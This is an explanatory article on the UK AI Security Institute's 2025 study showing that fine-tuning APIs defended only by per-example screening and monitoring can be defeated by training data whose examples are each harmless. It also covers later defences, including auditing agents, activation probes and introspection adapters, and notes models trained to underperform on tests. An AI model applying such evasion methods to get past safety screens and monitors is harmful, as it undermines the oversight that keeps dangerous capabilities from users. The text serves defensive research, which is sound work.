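# Fundamental limitations in defending LLM fine-tuning APIs: the UK AI Security Institute's 2025 study

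## How companies guard a fine-tuning service

Xander Davies, Eric Winsor and five colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford published *Fundamental Limitations in Defending LLM Finetuning APIs* in February 2025. They argue that a company that sells further training of its language models cannot prevent misuse by checking training examples or conversations one at a time, because harmful training can use only examples that are each harmless on their own.

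### What fine-tuning is and why customers buy it

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples to change how it behaves. A large language model's original training produces its weights, a very long list of numbers that determine how probable each possible continuation of a text is. In the most common kind of fine-tuning, each example pairs a prompt with the answer the customer wants, and training adjusts the weights to make similar answers more probable. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning*, the guide to a service the company is winding down, requires only ten examples and suggests starting with fifty good ones.

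Customers can partly customise a model's behaviour by writing instructions into every prompt. Microsoft's *Beyond the Prompt* (2026) argues for fine-tuning because instructions and retrieved documents do not change the model itself, while businesses want consistent behaviour at scale. The uses are often ordinary. When OpenAI opened fine-tuning of GPT-3.5 Turbo in 2023, it gave the examples of a model that always answers in German and one that keeps to a brand's tone of voice. Early testers had also shortened their prompts by up to 90% by training the instructions into the model, which made each call faster and cheaper.

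Some customers use fine-tuning to improve a model's skills as well as its style. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning now available for GPT‑4o* (2024) describes Genie, a software engineering assistant from the company Cosine. Genie runs on a version of GPT-4o fine-tuned on examples of real engineers at work. It scored 43.8% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing bugs in real software, which was the best result at the time. Other customers use fine-tuning for distillation, which trains a small, cheap model to do one task using a large model's answers. Microsoft, which sells fine-tuning of OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud, reported hundreds of customers for fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini in *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini* (2026).

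This variety makes the defender's work harder. Protein descriptions and customer-service replies are both ordinary things for a customer to upload, so an odd-looking dataset is weak evidence against the person who uploaded it.

### What the company keeps when it keeps the weights

A developer can let others fine-tune its model in two ways. It can publish the weights, so that anyone can download them and train them on anything, on their own machines, where the developer can't see the training. Or it can keep the weights and offer a fine-tuning API, a service to which customers upload examples. The company then trains the model on its own computers and gives the customer an address for sending prompts to the fine-tuned model. A model whose weights stay with the company is called a closed model.

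A company that offers fine-tuning through an API sees the training data before training starts, runs the training itself, and delivers every reply from the resulting model. It can refuse a job, withhold a model or close an account. *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* (2025), a paper on defences, therefore treats the API as a narrower target for attackers than open weights. How much this advantage helps the company depends on what it can learn at each stage.

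### Where the company can check

A company can screen customers before they upload any data. Microsoft (2026) requires approval for reinforcement fine-tuning of GPT-5, in which the model learns from grades on its own answers. OpenAI was less restrictive in August 2024, when it opened GPT-4o fine-tuning to developers on every paid tier. An approval process can establish who is asking and what they say they want, but not what their data contains. An attacker may also work for a respectable customer or have stolen its login.

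The next safeguard is screening the uploaded dataset. In 2023 OpenAI screened training data with both its Moderation API, a classifier for harmful text, and a second system built on GPT-4. By the time of the 2025 study, the company's stated rule, quoted by Davies and colleagues, was to reject a dataset that "contains too many examples that violate OpenAI's usage policies" or is intended to make the model produce such violations. Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)* describes a similar screen for violence, sexual content, hate and unfairness, and self-harm. If the screen finds harmful content above a set severity, the job fails, and the customer is told which categories were flagged and is not charged. Stopping a bad job at this stage uses the least compute, because training has not begun. But the screen checks only what the examples contain, not what a model will learn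 from them. Models generalise, so a dataset can change their behaviour on subjects that appear nowhere in it.

Companies can also protect the model during training. *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* lists adding the company's own examples of safe behaviour to the customer's data as an option, so that the model also trains on refusals while it learns the new task. This is meant to prevent damage rather than flag customers, so it also helps honest customers whose data would have weakened the model by accident. Neither OpenAI's guide nor Microsoft's page on safety evaluation describes such a step, so it is hard to tell how widely companies use it.

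After training, the company can test the model before releasing it. OpenAI's guide lists 13 categories of harm, including harassment, instructions for self-harm and advice on committing illicit acts. Each category has a pass threshold, and if too many of the model's answers in one category fail, OpenAI blocks deployment and tells the customer which category it was. Microsoft simulates conversations with the new model, scores the replies, and stores only whether the model is deployable. Such tests can detect a loss of safe behaviour whatever its cause, including training data that would pass any screen. But they only show how the model answers the questions the testers ask, and it may do well on all of those and badly on others.

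Finally, a company can check the conversations that customers have with the released model. A monitor is a model or classifier that reads a conversation and decides whether to flag it, and a company can place one between the customer and the model to hold back a prompt or a reply. For its services in general, OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* lists classifiers, reasoning models, blocklists and human review. Monitoring is the only check that shows what the customer does with the model, but it also intrudes the most on privacy. Microsoft lets some customers with highly confidential material apply to opt out of human review, and warns that abuse detection may then be less accurate.

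### Pointwise and multi-point defences

These checks happen at different times, but how much each one takes into account at once matters more to the 2025 study's argument. A pointwise defence evaluates each training example or conversation separately. A multi-point defence evaluates many together, so it can respond to patterns that don't appear in any single one.

Davies and colleagues rightly class OpenAI's rule about datasets with "too many" violating examples as a pointwise defence rather than a multi-point one, although it involves a count. The system checks each example in isolation and then counts the violations. If every example passes on its own, the count is zero, no matter how large the dataset is or what its examples amount to in combination.

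Microsoft's abuse monitoring is closer to the multi-point kind. It scores a customer's prompts and the model's replies over time by how often harmful content appears, how severe it is, and whether the customer repeats conduct that suggests intent, such as trying to get the model to ignore its rules. Suspicious patterns go to automated review and, in some unclear cases, to a human. Microsoft normally emails customers and gives them a chance to explain, but it may suspend those whose abuse is severe or recurring. However, much of the evidence consists of flags that classifiers have raised on single prompts and replies, so the system has far less evidence about a customer who never triggers a classifier.

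The safety test of a finished model fits neither definition neatly. All the training examples together shape the model, so in that sense the test covers the whole dataset, but only through the model's answers to a limited set of questions.

Davies and colleagues focused on pointwise screening of data and pointwise monitoring of conversations because they considered these two of the most common defences. They added that companies might find it hard to go beyond them because training datasets can be very large and a customer's suspicious conversations may be scattered among many unrelated, innocent ones.

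### Earlier attacks

Two papers form the historical background. Both tested OpenAI models of an older generation, which OpenAI's *Deprecations* lists for shutdown in October 2026.

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) found in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* that a small amount of fine-tuning could weaken a model's refusals of harmful requests, and that harmless data sometimes had the same effect to a lesser degree. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) suggested in a policy brief on the work that the training had probably removed the guardrails on existing bad behaviour rather than taught the models new bad behaviour. If so, a company cannot expect the harm a model will do to resemble the data used to fine-tune it.

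Halawi, Wei and colleagues (2024) reported in *Covert Malicious Finetuning* that content filters missed their covert training of GPT-4. They expected a "cat-and-mouse" contest in which attackers and defenders would keep outdoing each other. When they submitted openly harmful data, though, OpenAI's screen flagged 99% of it and rejected the job. At the time, OpenAI allowed only trusted commercial partners to fine-tune GPT-4, and Halawi and colleagues suggested similar limits for any closed model far more capable than the open ones. Davies and colleagues argue that the contest is uneven when the defender relies on pointwise checks alone.

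### Two aims and two rates

A defender wants to stop misuse without turning away honest customers. A company could achieve the first aim alone by refusing every job, or the second by accepting every job. *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* therefore states the task as a constrained problem: detect as much harm as possible while keeping the service useful for legitimate customers.

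Customers complain of wrongful refusals. In *Fine-tuning blocked*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a customer wrote that OpenAI had rejected their dataset as unsafe, even though the company's own moderation model flagged none of the entries and the same file had gone through on GPT-3.5. Outsiders cannot verify that account. There is stronger evidence in a second thread, *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, where a customer retrained a model with the same dataset and settings as an earlier one that had passed OpenAI's safety tests, and the new model failed. Someone replied that OpenAI had rolled out an update to prevent a recurrence, which suggests that the testing was at fault.

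Researchers judge a check by two rates. The detection rate, or true positive rate, is the share of harmful cases that the check flags. The false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it wrongly flags. Most checks produce a score, and the company acts when the score is above a threshold it chooses. A lower threshold catches more attackers but also flags more innocent customers, so a detection rate means little without the false positive rate. For example, *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (2025), which tested AI systems that inspect whole fine-tuning jobs, reported a detection rate of 50% at a false positive rate of 1%.

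When attackers are rare, even a false positive rate of 1% can mean that most flagged jobs are honest. Suppose, with invented figures, that a company receives 10,000 fine-tuning jobs, of which ten are malicious. A check with the rates just given would flag five of the ten, along with about 100 of the 9,990 honest jobs, so only about one flag in 21 would be correct. Halawi and colleagues express the same concern when they ask for high precision, meaning that most of what a check flags should be harmful, as well as high recall, another name for the detection rate.

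How the company responds to a flag matters as much as the rate. If employees review the flagged jobs, 105 is a manageable number, but if the company refuses them automatically, about 100 honest customers have their jobs refused in order to stop five attackers. A check that is good enough for judging whole jobs may also be unusable on single conversations. At the same 1% rate, a monitor would flag 100,000 of ten million harmless conversations, far more than most companies could have people read.

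## The case that checking examples one at a time cannot be enough

A company can usually raise its detection rate by training a better classifier or using a more capable model as its monitor. Davies and colleagues argue that no such improvement will be enough if the company still checks each example separately.

### Benign and unsuspicious examples

The argument depends on two definitions. Davies and colleagues call an exchange between a user and a model "benign" if both the message and the reply follow the provider's usage policy. They call it "unsuspicious" if the model was already likely enough to give that reply before fine-tuning.

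Researchers usually measure this likelihood as perplexity. A model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and gives each possible next token a probability. If a reply has n tokens with probabilities p₁ to pₙ, its perplexity is (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n). If every token has a probability of one half, the perplexity is 2. An ordinary sentence has low perplexity, while a message in cipher has high perplexity because the original model would almost never write it. The definition of "unsuspicious" requires a "sufficiently high" likelihood, with no exact cut-off.

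An attack is pointwise undetectable if every training example and every later conversation is both benign and unsuspicious. The study's central claim is that an attacker can build a harmful training set entirely from such examples.

"Benign" describes the user's request and the model's reply, so a benign exchange can still contain unpleasant text, such as a threatening letter that a customer wants translated. Under OpenAI's Model Spec, its published rules for model behaviour, models should carry out requests to translate or summarise content as long as they add no significant new information. Davies and colleagues assume that companies will keep allowing such requests. A company could forbid them, but translators and content moderators would lose a legitimate use of the model.

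The researchers also assume that "pointwise monitors should not detect these benign and unsuspicious samples". "Should not" differs from "cannot" here, because a company could build a filter that flags every such example, but that filter would also flag honest customers whose examples look the same.

### What one coin can reveal

An example with coins shows why a check might fail however good it is. Suppose two machines each flip a pair of coins. In the independent machine, both coins are fair and neither affects the other. In the matching machine, the first coin is fair and the second always lands the same way as the first.

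An inspector who sees a single coin from one of the machines cannot tell which machine it came from. Both machines give heads half the time, so the inspector's guess will be right half the time, whatever rule they use.

An inspector who sees whole pairs does much better. Suppose they look at ten pairs and decide that the machine is the matching one if all ten agree. They will always recognise the matching machine, and they will mistake the independent machine for it only when all ten pairs agree by chance, which has a probability of (1/2)¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024.

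A test that looks at one item at a time can separate two sources only as far as their single items differ. Statisticians measure this difference by total variation distance, the largest gap between an event's probabilities under the two sources. Any single-item test is equivalent to a list of items to flag, so its detection rate can exceed its false positive rate by at most this distance. For single coins the distance is 0, so the two rates must be equal. For one pair it is 1/2, because the matching machine always produces a match and the independent machine does so half the time. For ten pairs it is 1,023/1,024.

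If the distance between an attacker's individual examples and honest ones were 0.05, a monitor with a false positive rate of 1% could detect at most 6% of the attacker's examples. A more intelligent monitor would not raise that limit, because the distance depends only on the examples.

The coins are an idealisation, however. An example can be permitted and ordinary and still be more common in an attacker's upload than in honest customers' data. A check on single examples can then flag the attacker's more often, and counting flags across the whole upload can make even a small difference clear. A check that flags 6% of an attacker's examples and 1% of an honest customer's would produce about 60 flags in a thousand of the attacker's examples and about ten in a thousand of the honest customer's, which a company could easily tell apart. Counting stops helping only when the check flags both at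 the same rate. The strict result therefore requires that the attacker's examples, taken one at a time, do not differ at all from honest ones, and the definitions of "benign" and "unsuspicious" do not guarantee this.

The February text contains no theorem that closes this gap. Davies and colleagues argue from their definitions, from assumptions about usage policies and about how language models normally behave, and from a demonstration. A reviewer at the quantitative research company G-Research wrote in the company's *NeurIPS paper reviews 2025 #4* (2026) that the work is more a way of "formalising the underlying limitation" than another exploit. That is fair if "formalising" refers to the definitions, which make the problem precise enough to discuss, rather than to a mathematical proof. The researchers rely on their experiments when they write that a defender using only pointwise monitors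 "demonstrably cannot win".

### The test on OpenAI's models

Davies and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini through OpenAI's public API, using two versions of their attack, A and B. They then gave the models multiple-choice questions that had not appeared in training, 61 about improvised explosives and 39 about stealing copyrighted material. OpenAI's policies prohibit answering either kind. Each question had four options, so random guessing would get about 25% right.

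OpenAI screened the training data, and both versions passed. For comparison, the researchers repeated two earlier covert methods that Halawi and colleagues had published in 2024, and the same screen stopped part of the data for one of them.

The researchers also built two monitors, which they considered stronger than OpenAI's data screen. Both used o1-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, with written instructions. One checked for violations of the Model Spec, and the other checked for conversations that were unusual or might be attempts to get around a safety mechanism. The researchers refined the instructions on a mixture of datasets, including harmless questions that safety systems tend to refuse by mistake, but did not tune them against any of the attacks. They counted a question as blocked if the model refused it or a monitor flagged the conversation.

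GPT-4o gave the following shares of correct answers that nothing blocked:

| Method | Subject | No monitor | Both monitors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version A | Explosives | 98.4% | 96.7% |
| Version A | Copyright | 100% | 100% |
| Version B | Explosives | 98.4% | 82.0% |
| Version B | Copyright | 100% | 87.2% |
| First earlier method | Explosives | 62.3% | 16.4% |
| First earlier method | Copyright | 100% | 28.2% |
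| Second earlier method | Explosives | 90.2% | 34.4% |
| Second earlier method | Copyright | 94.9% | 23.1% |

Together the monitors blocked between 66% and 77% of the conversations from the earlier methods but almost none from version A. The researchers also tested GPT-4o mini, and neither model scored consistently higher across the attacks and subjects.

The results for version B are harder to interpret. Nearly all of the drop in its scores came from the monitor for suspicious conversations. Davies and colleagues read the monitor's explanations and concluded that it was doing its task incorrectly, flagging conversations because of harmful text in the prompt even though the request itself was allowed. They count these flags as errors. A defender could reasonably count them as successes, because every flagged conversation was part of an attack. The right view depends on how many honest conversations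 the monitor would flag for the same reason. If it would flag many, it would be impractical for a company to use. Either way, version B was not completely undetectable by the monitors in the test.

A more capable monitor helps against the earlier methods, which hid a message inside strange-looking conversations. The o1-mini monitor missed many of these conversations, partly because its instructions never defined "suspicious", and the researchers expect that a better monitor would catch nearly all of them. When they used Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet instead, it decoded users' hidden messages and flagged far more of them as violations, although it often failed to decode the replies. A better monitor would not help with the coins, because a single coin contains no message to find, and this is what the researchers mean by a limit that better monitors cannot remove.

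Davies and colleagues also considered a stricter company that allows no harmful text in training data. The attacks still worked on GPT-4o, though less reliably. With both monitors on, version A scored 96.7% on explosives and 69.2% on copyright, and version B scored 78.7% and 71.8%. Version A's training examples no longer met the definition of "unsuspicious" in this setting, so only version B supports the full claim.

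### How much the test supports

The test sets were too small for fine comparisons between the versions to be reliable. At the usual 95% confidence level, a score of 39 out of 39 is compatible with a true success rate as low as about 91%, and version B's 50 out of 61 with anything from about 70% to 90%. The difference between 98.4% and 96.7% is a single question. All of these scores are far above the 25% that guessing would give, so the small test sets do not cast doubt on the main finding.

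Language models wrote the questions, and the researchers kept only those on which several models agreed on the answer. They acknowledge that the explosives set may contain wrong answers, since models can agree on a mistake. The selection also favoured questions that models could already answer. A near-perfect score therefore shows that fine-tuning released knowledge the model already had and did little damage to it, but not that an attacker could gain expertise the model lacked. The researchers suggest that harder questions would better reveal small losses of ability. They withheld the explosives questions as too dangerous to publish, so anyone who wants to check that half of the results has to ask them for access.

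Multiple-choice questions also make the danger look more immediate than it is. Choosing one of four options conveys at most two bits, and an attacker who can write a question with the correct answer among the options already knows a good deal. The researchers also assumed that the attacker had similar questions with known answers, though they expect the attack to work without them. They describe an extension to free-form answers that would keep the same guarantees, but they did not test it and note that it might weaken the model's abilities.

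Davies and colleagues designed the attack only to get past pointwise checks. They briefly discuss how an attacker might make detection harder for a multi-point check, but they did not test their attack against one. They ask others to study what such checks can and cannot do, and other researchers have since tested some of them.

In their impact statement, the researchers say they do not believe theirs is "the most practical attack" compared with other strategies, and conclude that publishing it does not increase the risk in the short term. This does not weaken their argument, because one working example is enough to refute the claim that pointwise checks are sufficient, even if attackers would choose other methods. But a company cannot learn from the study how often to expect such attacks, or how much harm they would do compared with simpler ones.

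### Diffuse threats

Davies and colleagues call their attack an example of a diffuse threat, in which a series of actions or pieces of data, each harmless on its own, leads to an unacceptable result. In their other example, someone adds many subtle weaknesses to a large codebase, and these cause a security failure only in combination. They also warn that an attacker could plant individually harmless examples in the enormous public datasets that companies use for a model's original training. They think this might be especially hard to stop, because the company could not feasibly examine large groups of examples together.

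*Fundamental limitations in defending LLM fine-tuning APIs* cites, among other sources for the idea, alignment researcher Paul Christiano's 2021 post *low stakes alignment*, which is about the decisions of AI systems, not the conduct of customers. Christiano calls a situation low-stakes if people care about a system's average behaviour over a long time and very little about any small number of decisions. This gives people time to notice bad behaviour and retrain the system. Christiano argues that such a situation can still be dangerous if people can't understand what the system is doing, because things may then "deteriorate in a thousand tiny pieces". In the fine-tuning attack, too, no single piece looks important, but a company that approves a bad dataset may have released a harmful model before it has any behaviour to correct.

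Davies and colleagues think diffuse threats favour the attacker because detecting them requires auditing that takes a lot of resources and tends to raise false alarms. The coins illustrate both problems. Suppose an inspector watches 1,000 machines, each flipping a coin repeatedly, and suspects that two of them are secretly linked so that they always agree. There are 499,500 possible pairs to check. After ten flips each, about 488 unlinked pairs will have agreed every time by chance. If the link might involve three machines instead of two, the inspector has more than 166 million groups to check.

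More flips can quickly reduce the false alarms. After twenty flips, the inspector should expect fewer than one unlinked pair to have matched every time. An inspector who already knows which two machines to compare needs very few flips. So the attacker's advantage depends on how much data the defender can examine together and how well the defender can guess what pattern to look for. Davies and colleagues give good reasons to expect that looking for patterns across examples will take a lot of resources, but they did not measure how much it would take for a real fine-tuning service.

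### A narrower title

Davies and colleagues released the study in February 2025 as *Fundamental Limitations in Defending LLM Finetuning APIs*, which could suggest that every defence of a fine-tuning API faces the same limit. By October they had changed the title to *Fundamental Limitations in Pointwise Defences of LLM Finetuning APIs*, the name it carries in the main conference track of NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine learning conference (Davies, Winsor and colleagues, 2025). The new title fits the evidence better because the experiments concerned only pointwise checks, which examine examples one at a time.

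The abstract changed in a similar direction. In February, Davies and colleagues ended it by encouraging others to develop defences that address the limitations of pointwise checks, without saying what kind. In the NeurIPS version, they write that their results suggest "focusing research efforts on mitigations towards multi-point defences". They also added that monitors can easily flag the examples used in earlier attacks as suspicious, which makes clearer what was new about their own attacks.

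One page on the AI Security Institute's website summarises the study by Davies and colleagues as showing that current defences against the misuse of fine-tuning "are ineffective". That claim is broader than the experiments can support. The study's February abstract, reproduced on another page of the site, limits the claim to pointwise detection. The full paper lists several defences that are not pointwise, including safety tests of the finished model and probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's internal activations instead of its text. The researchers did not test these defences against their attack, and they encouraged others to do so.

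## The case that broader detection can still work

Later researchers mostly accepted the 2025 study's argument and looked for checks that use more information than a single example contains. The G-Research reviewer wrote that methods covering many examples together now feel "unavoidable" for future fine-tuning services. In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, Sarah Egler, John Schulman and Nicholas Carlini adopted the study's term "pointwise undetectable" for the attacks that are hardest to catch.

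A company that sells fine-tuning can learn more by examining several samples together and by inspecting the model's internals.

### Auditing a whole fine-tuning job

Egler, Schulman and Carlini built an auditing agent, an AI system that inspects a fine-tuning job after training and before the customer gets the model. The agent has access to the dataset, the original model and the fine-tuned model, and it can use its tools in any order. It can read individual training examples, have other models summarise the whole dataset in chunks, and ask the original and fine-tuned models the same question to compare their replies. It can also run a standard safety benchmark of 330 harmful requests, adapt that benchmark to something it found in the data, and write and run code. After about 20 steps, it gives the job a risk score from 0 to 10.

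The agent needs both the training data and the model because some harmful models misbehave only when a question takes the form they were trained to respond to. An agent that has read the data can guess that form and test the guess on the model.

The researchers tested the agent on 13 models that they had fine-tuned through OpenAI's API, eight harmful and five harmless. They audited each model 20 times with each set of tools, so each set had 160 audits of harmful models and 100 of harmless ones. The table gives the share of harmful audits that the agent flagged at three false positive rates:

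| Tools | 0% | 1% | 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard benchmark only | 0.6% | 19.4% | 29.4% |
| Questioning the models only | 0% | 1.4% | 6.9% |
| Reading the data only | 18.1% | 23.1% | 43.1% |
| Data and questioning | 5.6% | 20.3% | 40.4% |
| Data, questioning and adapted benchmark | 45.3% | 47.7% | 57.6% |
| The same, plus data summaries and code | 6.2% | 56.2% | 60.1% |

At a false positive rate of 1%, the agent with the fullest set of tools caught an average of 56.2% of attacks across eight methods, nearly three times as many as with the benchmark alone. It caught each method at least some of the time and did worst on one whose data contained no visible hint of the harm. A real attacker would choose the method most likely to get through, so the average probably overstates how well the agent would do in practice.

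The eight attacks did not include the one Davies and colleagues designed for the 2025 study. Some of the eight used ciphers, so their examples were not all unsuspicious in that study's sense, although all eight datasets passed content moderation and the researchers describe every example in them as harmless. The 56.2% figure is therefore weak evidence of how often the agent would catch the 2025 attack. That attack leaves a pattern across its examples, which could help an agent that reads many of them, but no single example would prompt the agent to look.

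### What a false positive rate of 1% means

A handful of harmless audits can decide whether the agent looks useful. With 100 harmless audits, a false positive rate of 1% is a single audit. If the company raises the threshold to stop flagging that one audit, the agent with the fullest set of tools catches 10 of the 160 harmful audits instead of 90. Removing only the code tool has a similar effect at the 1% rate, where detection falls to 4.2%, but hardly changes detection at the 5% rate.

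One false alarm in 100 is compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with a true rate from about 0.03% to 5.4%. Even that range is too optimistic, because it is calculated as if the audits covered 100 different customers, when they were repeated audits of five models. Those models' training data covered general instructions, helpful replies, proteins and disease, the Kashmiri language, and examples of insecure code for teaching, which is a far narrower range than real customers upload.

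This uncertainty matters for the hypothetical company that receives 10,000 jobs, ten of them malicious. At the measured rates, the agent would catch about six of the ten and wrongly flag about 100 honest jobs, so about one flag in 19 would be correct. If the true false positive rate were 5.4%, only about one flag in 100 would be correct, and if it were 0.03%, about two in three would be. Allowing a 5% false positive rate would gain the company almost nothing, because the agent would still catch about six malicious jobs but would flag about 500 honest ones.

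A second audit of the flagged jobs could remove many of the false alarms. If it had the same error rates as the first and its mistakes were unrelated, it would confirm about three of the six malicious jobs and one of the 100 honest ones. Three in four of the remaining flags would be correct, but seven of the ten attackers would have got through. In practice the mistakes would probably be related, since a harmless model that looks suspicious once is likely to look suspicious again.

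Egler and colleagues tried something similar. Ten agents audited the same job, and another agent read their reports, could check their work, and gave the final score. Using only the data and questioning, the group caught 49.4% with no false positives, while a single agent with the same tools caught 5.6%. This may be the most encouraging result in the paper, because it suggests that many of a single agent's errors are specific to one investigation and would not recur in another. Still, no false positives in 100 audits would be compatible with a true false-positive rate of up to 3.6%.

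Some false alarms also had a real cause. The model fine-tuned on Kashmiri sometimes failed to refuse harmful requests, although its answers were not very helpful or coherent. Knowing this would help a company decide whether the model is safe to release, but would mislead it about whether the customer is an attacker. Better auditors may make this problem worse, since a skilled enough questioner can get harmful answers even from a harmless model.

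The agent ran on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, a model from 2025, so the figures may understate what a current model could do. The researchers could not use the more capable Claude Opus 4 because its safeguards made it refuse to work with some of the dangerous material. A company that wants to use its best model as an auditor may first have to relax that model's safeguards.

### Reading the model's activations

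Looking inside a language model means reading its activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes a text. Jack Youstra and colleagues trained a probe to do this in *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks*. For each conversation, the probe computes a weighted sum of the activations from one of the model's middle layers and converts it into a probability that the conversation is harmful. The company can block conversations whose probability is above a threshold and send those just below it for review.

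Like a pointwise monitor, a probe classifies one conversation at a time. But it reads activations, which depend on the fine-tuned model's weights as well as the text, and every training example has helped shape those weights. Two models with different training can therefore produce different activations from the same text. The limit on pointwise monitors concerns what the text alone can reveal, so it does not rule out a successful probe.

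Youstra and colleagues trained one probe on activations from several fine-tuned copies of Meta's open 70-billion-parameter model Llama 3.1, some harmless and some taught to answer harmful requests in cipher. They tested the probe on seven ciphers, three of which were not in its training data. Its accuracy was above 99% on six of them and 96.8% on the seventh, which was one of the three new ones. A leading model that read only the text, with instructions to reject encrypted messages, caught fewer than half of the harmful requests in the cipher where it performed worst. The probe probably did better because a model has to decode a request's meaning before it can answer, however the request is written.

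The researchers describe the probe's false positive rates as "low to moderate", which could be a problem for a service with heavy traffic. The probe's lowest accuracy on the harmless fine-tunes was 99.6%. If all of those errors were false alarms, it would flag 40,000 of every ten million harmless conversations.

The probe also needed relevant training examples. It did poorly on ciphers when the researchers trained it only on ordinary text, and improved sharply when they added a single family of ciphers. They did not train it on the kind of attack in the 2025 study and left that test to future work, so its success with ciphers may not carry over. An honest content moderator's conversations also contain harmful text, so a probe that reacts to dangerous subjects would flag those conversations too. The probe would have to distinguish answering a forbidden question from carrying out a permitted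 task.

In *CANARY*, Parekh (2026) tried to detect harmful fine-tuning without any labelled examples of harm. The method runs the original and fine-tuned models on 10 to 30 ordinary prompts from the customer's field and subtracts one set of activations from the other. Another network, called a sparse autoencoder, breaks the result into features, and the method discards those that mainly reflect writing style. The score is the size of what remains, so a high score means that training has changed more than the model's style.

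Parekh mixed harmful medical advice into otherwise harmless training data. On a model with half a billion parameters, the score separated contaminated from clean fine-tuning perfectly, even when only 1% of the examples were harmful. A method that checked the model's replies for harm found nothing until the harmful share reached 7.5%. Harmless changes, such as training on a legal persona, did not raise the score.

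The method was weaker on one of the three other models in the test, where the separation measure was about 0.82 (1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance). The measure also fell to between 0.82 and 0.86 under low-rank fine-tuning, a common method that trains only a small set of added weights. The company running a fine-tuning API chooses the method, but it has a reason to choose this one because it is cheap. The largest model tested had only about two billion parameters, and Parekh names scaling to models of 70 billion or more as the most important open problem.

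*CANARY* adds a way to look for harm without knowing its form in advance, which would help a defender facing a new attack. But the contaminated examples in its test were openly harmful advice, which a pointwise filter might also have caught. The attack in the 2025 study drew out knowledge the model already had, so it might leave a smaller or different trace in the activations.

### Asking the model what it has learned

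Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, trained models to describe what they had learned from fine-tuning. They fine-tuned hundreds of copies of Llama 3.3, each to have a known habit, such as playing down fire risks. They then trained an adapter, a small set of extra weights, to make any copy it was attached to describe its own habit when asked. The adapter also works on other models fine-tuned from the same original. A company could therefore train one adapter for each model it sells and attach it to every customer's version before release.

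The researchers tested the adapter on nine models that had learned to answer harmful requests in cipher, a behavior absent from the adapter's training. They asked each model a fixed set of questions, and another system condensed the replies into the five most likely habits. A run counted as a success if any of the five was right. The average success rate was 57.8%, and the method identified seven of the nine models at least once in five runs. The models' replies indicated that they no longer refused harmful requests, but never mentioned the cipher. Knowing about the lost refusals is more useful to a defender than knowing about the cipher, because it is a reason to withhold the model even if nobody knows how the attacker trained it.

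The 57.8% is not comparable to the auditing agent's 56.2%, because the first is the chance that at least one of five guesses is right and the second is a detection rate at a fixed false positive rate. A company would also need to know how often the adapter makes honest customers' models report behaviour they have not learned. In another experiment, the researchers looked for models that deliberately do badly on tests. The adapter reported this habit in 33.0% of replies from two models that had it and 15.8% of replies from models that did not, which gives some reason for concern about false reports.

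Larger models described themselves better. In one model family, the share of correct descriptions rose from 37.7% at 0.6 billion parameters to 77.3% at 14 billion. Shenoy and colleagues did not test the adapter on an attack like the one in the 2025 study.

### A direct test on the study's attack

Of these groups, only Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Transfer*, tested a check on the kind of data used in the 2025 study. They reconstructed training examples for both versions of the attack, using harmless questions. For each version, they mixed 1,035 of these examples with 1,035 ordinary multiple-choice questions and asked OpenAI's GPT-5 to pick out the reconstructed ones. They gave GPT-5 a description of the attack and the key to reading the examples. It flagged every reconstructed example and none of the ordinary questions.

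This perfect score is consistent with the claim that nobody can detect such examples, because the judge had the key. A company screening uploads does not know which attack to expect, or whether there is one. Someone would first have to discover the pattern by studying many examples together, which is the multi-point work that Davies and colleagues recommend. The test shows that filtering is easy once the pattern is known.

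The comparison examples also made the task easier. The 2025 study's argument concerns honest examples that look like the attacker's, but those used for comparison were ordinary multiple-choice questions, which do not. The judge could therefore have scored perfectly by flagging every request that resembled the attack, a rule that would also flag honest customers whose requests resembled it. Including such requests would have made the test much harder and closer to what a company faces.

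Draganov and colleagues also created poisoned data that none of the 11 data-level defences they tried could reliably stop, even when they told the judge how the attack worked. Questioning the trained models worked better but raised many false alarms. A judge saw something wrong in all the evaluations of models with the basic version of the attack, but also in 30% of those of a clean model. Questioning worked much less well when the planted behaviour appeared only in response to a trigger. The researchers recommend that companies add audits of the trained model and checks of its activations to any data filters they use.

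Most of these checks have not been tested against a determined attacker who knows about them. Youstra and colleagues did not test their probe this way. Egler and colleagues tried to distract their own auditing agent and failed, but they think a sophisticated attacker might succeed. Results for a different defence, training meant to make openly released models resist harmful fine-tuning, are a reason for caution. In *A Few Steps Further*, Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026) found that the protected model became more harmful in all 72 of their tests when the attacker persisted.

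## What follows for companies that sell fine-tuning of closed models

The 2025 study weakens part of the usual argument for keeping a model closed, which is that the company can watch how people use it and refuse those who misuse it. A developer that publishes the weights permanently gives up both abilities. But if a company relies only on automatic checks of individual examples and conversations, an attacker can get forbidden answers without ever giving it a clear reason to refuse.

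Stanford HAI's policy brief on the earlier attacks had made a stronger claim, that closed models with a fine-tuning API are "much closer to open-access models in risk profile". The comparison is fair for a model's own refusals, because a company cannot rely on them once customers can retrain the model. But it is too strong in other respects, because the company still controls the service.

Records can help even after an attack has succeeded. In the test by Draganov and colleagues, a judge given a description of the 2025 attack found every reconstructed example. A company that learns of a new attack pattern could therefore search its stored datasets to find customers who used that pattern earlier. It can also compare jobs across accounts and notice when similar data is repeatedly resubmitted after a rejection.

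Finally, the company can withdraw a model, which no developer can do with weights that people have already downloaded. When OpenAI retires GPT-4o on 14 January 2027, its customers' fine-tuned versions will stop working too. Withdrawal greatly hinders a fraudster who needs the model every day, but does very little against someone who needed only one set of instructions and already has them.

### Open service with layered checks

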